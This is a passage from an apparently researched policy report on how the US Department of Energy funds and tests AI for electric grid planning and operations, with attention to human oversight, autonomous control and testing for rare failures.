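CyberScoop reported that CESER's budget request for fiscal year 2026 would move one of its divisions from traditional cybersecurity research to "AI dominance" and the ability to keep operating during an attack. For 2027, the administration proposed shifting CESER further towards AI while cutting its funding by 16 per cent, according to MeriTalk. *Energy Department leans on AI to harden the grid, military installations* (Federal News Network, November 2026) reported that officials were using AI to find weaknesses in the grid and to model how critical systems depend on one another.

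Of the four risk categories from 2024, AI-FORTS most directly addresses hostile use of AI and attacks on AI systems. Protecting AI from tampering should also reduce some supply chain risks. The programme has no separate aim for unintentional failure, although its mission includes making AI in energy systems "trustworthy". Better cybersecurity would not correct a battery model that misjudges an ice storm. Preventing that failure requires testing the model in unfamiliar conditions, with operators who have to decide whether to trust its output.

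## What the department has funded and its laboratories have tested

DOE's broadest AI programmes support scientific research, and the grid is one of their many subjects. They deal less with who should control equipment than the 2024 reports do, but they show which tools DOE is willing to fund.

### From FASST to the Genesis Mission

In July 2024 DOE proposed Frontiers in Artificial Intelligence for Science, Security and Technology (FASST). DOE planned to prepare the national laboratories' data for training AI, build more powerful computers, develop trustworthy models and apply them to science, energy and national security. It expected a more resilient grid to be one of many benefits. Senators Joe Manchin and Lisa Murkowski introduced a bill that month to authorise the programme at $2.4 billion a year for five years. The bill lapsed when the congressional session ended in January 2025.

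The Genesis Mission, which President Trump created through Executive Order 14363 in November 2025, covers many of the same topics. It combines the laboratories' supercomputers, data and experimental facilities with AI, and aims to double the productivity and impact of American research within a decade.

In February 2026 DOE set 26 challenges for the Genesis Mission, including "Scaling the Grid to Power the American Economy". *Energy Department Announces 26 Genesis Mission Science and Technology Challenges* (2026) promises decisions "up to 20–100 times faster" and improvements of up to 10 per cent in the cost and reliability of electricity. The full text of the challenge, in DOE's *Genesis Mission National Science and Technology Challenges*, gives 10 per cent as a minimum ("at least 10%") rather than a maximum. Neither document gives a baseline.

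The speed target covers planning, the connection of new customers and generators, daily operations and security, and its effects differ greatly between them. If engineers need a year to study whether a large data centre can safely connect, working 20 to 100 times faster would cut that to 4 to 18 days, which still leaves time for a person to check the result. The same improvement would shorten a five-minute dispatch cycle to 3 to 15 seconds, and nobody can review a new plan for a whole region in 3 seconds.

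### Human oversight in the grid and reactor challenges

DOE's text for the grid challenge does not mention human oversight. It proposes deep learning and reinforcement learning, although the laboratories had warned in 2024 that reinforcement learning typically lacks the accuracy to stay within the grid's limits.

For nuclear reactors, the same document proposes AI that helps to design, license, build and operate plants "with human-in-the-loop workflows". DOE also wants a human in the loop in factory automation, and human approval in a system for responding to nuclear emergencies. The grid challenge, by contrast, doesn't mention human oversight. This is weak evidence of a policy, because each challenge takes up only about a page, and those on data centres and water supply don't mention it either.

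DOE was more specific in its call for funding applications, *The Genesis Mission* (2026), which was issued on March 17 and offered about $294 million across all subjects. For grid operations, it asked for decision support tools that recommend control actions, dispatch and ways to reduce risk in real time. The tools should be transparent enough for operators to "understand and validate these recommendations". The AI would therefore advise operators, though DOE did not say that a person must approve every action.

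One of the reactor topics, by contrast, is titled "Autonomous Power Plant Operations", although the challenge that led to it specifies a human in the loop. The topic describes AI that detects anomalies and recommends actions, but DOE also encouraged applicants to demonstrate "autonomous reactors". DOE asked all the reactor projects for "human oversight appropriate for high consequence systems". The challenge that led to the call for operators' tools does not specify a human in the loop.

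DOE and its researchers use the word "autonomous" loosely. In one of the resulting reactor projects, a team led by Georgia Tech will build AI for "autonomous operations" in small reactors that recommends actions "under human supervision", according to the project list of Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL). The team expects such reactors to have few staff and rely on remote supervision, a reason to automate that doesn't apply to a fully staffed grid control room.

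### Grid projects among the 2026 awards

On July 22, 2026, DOE selected 278 Genesis Mission projects. DOE's announcement, *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects Selected* (2026), names no grid projects, but PNNL has published summaries of three grid projects that it leads or has joined, and other laboratories have described two more awards.

| Project | Leader | Proposed use of AI | Type |
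|---|---|---|---|
| SwiftFlow-EMT | PNNL | Speed up simulations of very fast electrical disturbances | Planning |
| Scenario selection for grid resilience | Arizona State University | Reduce thousands of possible futures to a few for detailed study | Planning |
| Uncertainty in grid planning and operations | Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) | Generate weather and demand scenarios for investment plans | Planning |
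| GridFM | Brookhaven National Laboratory | Simulate the effects of adding large new loads | Mainly planning |
| AURORA-AI | University of Alaska Fairbanks | Real-time AI for Alaskan utilities | Operations, but whether it advises or controls is unclear |

SwiftFlow-EMT would use AI to speed up grid simulation without replacing established methods. Large data centres and the electronic converters that connect solar panels and batteries to the grid can change their behaviour very quickly, so engineers study them with simulations that use very short time steps and therefore run slowly. PNNL's surrogate model would screen many cases and send selected ones to a full simulation. It would approximate the whole of a small grid but only the area of interest in a large one, where conventional software would handle the rest. The first phase lasts nine months and aims for a laboratory proof of concept.

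The Arizona State team will test its method on the north-eastern United States. Detailed models take too long to run for every possible future, so a faster AI model will explore many of them and select a representative few. The team aims to cut computing time by 60 per cent with no loss of quality. ASU (2026) presents the work as a way to make the grid more resilient, but a method that keeps only representative futures may discard the rare storms that a resilient grid must withstand. MIT's project addresses this risk with a technique meant to keep the dangerous cases when it shortens the list. MIT will test it on New England and Texas.

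DOE also funds some tools to support grid operators. Larson reported that the July awards included such tools, and PNNL (2026) expected the funding to improve operations as well as planning. Outside the Genesis Mission, DOE's Office of Electricity has a funding call subtitled "Human-Centric Analytics for Resilient & Modernized Power sYstems". The Department of Energy's *HARMONY* notice set deadlines of February 2025 for first proposals and April 2026 for full applications, so the call survived the change of administration. The *Genesis Mission* page of the National Laboratory of the Rockies (NLR) lists AURORA-AI, short for "Alaska Utility Resilience and Optimization Using Real-Time AI". "Optimization" could mean recommending settings or changing them.

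None of the four planning projects would put AI in charge of grid equipment. DOE announced another 12 large awards in October, worth $159 million, and at least nine of them are unrelated to the grid. DOE's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026) uses "Super Intelligence" where earlier documents used "AI", but the projects are ordinary applications of AI to research.

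One of those projects, MOAT-Core, aims to run particle accelerators autonomously. Its researchers have already used their software, Osprey, for various tasks at nearly a dozen accelerators. DOE therefore does not object to AI control in general. But DOE owns many of these accelerators, and a mistaken command to one might waste an experiment or damage equipment without causing a blackout.

The awards indicate DOE's priorities but do not authorize anyone to install the tools. A utility using one in a transmission control room would still have to comply with NERC's reliability standards. DOE warned in July that selection did not guarantee funding.

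### GridFM and its solver

GridFM, a foundation model for the grid, has the largest published budget of these projects. DOE announced the award on September 1, according to the American Public Power Association. The award provides $14.2 million over three years. Brookhaven will keep $3.9 million and share the rest with partners that include NLR, several New York utilities and the state's grid operator.

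Brookhaven National Laboratory's *Brookhaven Lab to Lead $14M AI Project for Nation's Electric Grid* sets a goal for GridFM of simulating 1 billion scenarios in 24 hours. That is about 11,600 a second, roughly 70 times as fast as operators' software in the Western Interconnection now checks single failures. Checking all 1.25 billion pairs of failures there at that speed would take 30 hours, which is fast enough for planning but 360 times too slow for a five-minute operating cycle. The comparison is rough because simulating a new data centre is a different calculation from testing the loss of two lines.

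Hendrik Hamann, who leads the project, sees uses beyond planning. In Brookhaven National Laboratory's *Stony Brook AI Expert Highlights Grid Innovation at Genesis Mission Summit*, he says that engineers without AI "plan and operate the grid scenario-poor". His slides contrasted studies of thousands of scenarios with studies of billions.

Brookhaven National Laboratory's *From Vision to Reality* describes GENCO, a solver that researchers have already built. It performs three kinds of grid calculation that normally need separate programs. GENCO represents the grid as a graph whose nodes are buses, the points where lines, generators and customers connect. A neural network uses this graph to predict the state of the grid. Corrective layers then make the prediction physically consistent, and a final stage turns it into a feasible answer for the task. Brookhaven gives 10,000 buses as the largest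 grid size and reports substantial gains in performance.

Like the projection method that the laboratories described in 2024, these corrections are only as accurate as the grid data they use. An engineer who uses GENCO for planning can check for out-of-date data, but a controller acting on GENCO's output every few seconds would have no such check.

Researchers foresee such models moving closer to control. NLR's *Generative Artificial Intelligence for the Power Grid* lists "control and operations support" among their possible uses, along with forecasting and spotting faulty equipment. A model could support control by giving an operator a better estimate of the grid's condition or by supplying the numbers for an automatic command. The second use would need much stronger evidence.

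### Language models for operators and engineers

In 2024, NLR, then the National Renewable Energy Laboratory, proposed eGridGPT, a language-model assistant for control rooms. It would interpret grid data and operating procedures and suggest how to handle problems such as an overloaded line. A digital twin, a simulation that follows the state of the real grid, would test each suggestion before the operator decided what to do.

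This design gives the operator a simulation to consult alongside the assistant's written explanation. If the assistant recommends opening a breaker, the simulation can show which lines would carry the extra power. But the assistant and the digital twin may rely on the same measurements. A failed sensor could then mislead both, and their agreement might make the operator more confident in a bad suggestion. The proposal is good evidence of how NLR wanted to divide the work between people and AI, but showing that the division works would require trials in which operators faced some wrong suggestions.

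Argonne National Laboratory has tested a similar idea for engineering studies, described in *GridMind* (2025) by Hongwei Jin, Kibaek Kim and Jonghwan Kwon. An engineer types a question in ordinary language, and AI agents choose which calculations to run. One agent handles optimal power flow, which finds the cheapest generator outputs that respect the grid's limits. Another tests N-1 contingencies, in which a single component such as a line or generator fails. Conventional solvers perform the calculations, and the language model explains the results.

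Jin, Kim and Kwon tried several language models on standard IEEE test networks, which engineers use to compare methods. All the models produced correct solutions, and the smaller models were about as accurate as the larger ones and answered faster. This supports the narrow but useful conclusion that a language model can choose a suitable program, run it and report the answer without inventing the numbers. The accuracy comes largely from the solvers, so the results are weak evidence about the models' own judgement. If an engineer asks about the wrong line, the solver will still return a correct result for that line.

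GridMind was not connected to equipment in these tests. An engineer asked the questions and decided what to do with the answers, so GridMind served as decision support. Its agents chose their own sequence of calculations, but that autonomy is much less dangerous than being able to open a breaker.

### Control without an operator

NLR researchers who study autonomous energy systems instead want distributed energy resources to coordinate themselves continuously, because there will be too many for operators to instruct one at a time.

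One method works rather like a price. Suppose the voltage on a street must not exceed 1.05 times its normal value. A coordinator measures the voltage *V* and updates a signal, λ:

new λ = max(0, old λ + α × (*V* − 1.05))

The constant α sets how strongly the signal reacts. With α = 20, a starting λ of 0 and a measured voltage of 1.06, the new signal is 0.2. Each device then adjusts based on its own costs and the signal. For instance, a battery might start to charge while a solar panel reduces its output. If the voltage falls to 1.052, it is still above the limit, so λ rises to 0.24 and the devices adjust a little further. Once the voltage drops below the limit, the signal weakens. Nobody approves the individual changes, but engineers choose the limit, α and how far each device may adjust.

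The method responds to a measured voltage, so it can correct for some errors in the engineers' model of the street. Researchers can also prove, under stated assumptions, that the voltage will settle close to the permitted range. But the devices can overreact if α is too large, and a broken sensor or a slow connection can make those assumptions false.

The laboratory and Holy Cross Energy, a Colorado electricity cooperative, tried this kind of control in four homes at Basalt Vista, a housing development. The software coordinated equipment such as solar panels, batteries, car chargers and water heaters. Unlike a standard test network, a field trial exposes software to real weather, residents and communications. But if each home could shift 10 kilowatts, the four together would shift only 40 kilowatts, compared with 500 megawatts for a fleet of 100,000 home batteries.

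This is the clearest case of autonomous operation in the laboratories' grid research, but at its core it uses an explicit formula, which is closer to automatic generation control than to a neural network. Its success would be evidence that software can manage many small devices without an operator, but only weak evidence that a learned model could safely do the same.

### From test networks to rare emergencies

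Good average results are weak evidence about rare failures. If a controller handles *n* independent emergencies without a failure, engineers can be about 95 per cent confident that its failure rate is below 3/*n*. A controller that passes 300 tests out of 300 could therefore still fail in nearly 1 emergency in 100. Ruling out a rate above 1 in 100,000 with the same confidence would take about 300,000 tests without a failure.

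Computers can run that many tests. At GridFM's target speed, 300,000 scenarios would take about 26 seconds. The tests must also resemble the emergencies the controller will meet, which is harder to achieve. If every simulated storm leaves the communications network intact, running 300,000 of them will not show what the controller does when half its sensors stop sending data. Using one AI model to test another can also hide a fault if both learned from the same records and have the same gap in their training.

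Physical testbeds can expose some of these problems. In the grid challenge, DOE proposes to use Idaho National Laboratory's Critical Infrastructure Test Range Complex and NLR's ARIES platform, where researchers can test how software and real equipment behave together. DOE also required applicants for its grid modelling and operations topics to include an electricity industry partner that could provide real data, and to spend at least a fifth of their effort on demonstration.

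A utility could go further by running a new tool beside its operators for a year without letting it send commands. Engineers could then compare the tool's choices with the operators'. The comparison would be most informative on the worst days, but a year may contain only a few. Engineers also couldn't observe how the grid would have responded to the tool's own commands, so they would have to estimate that with another simulation.
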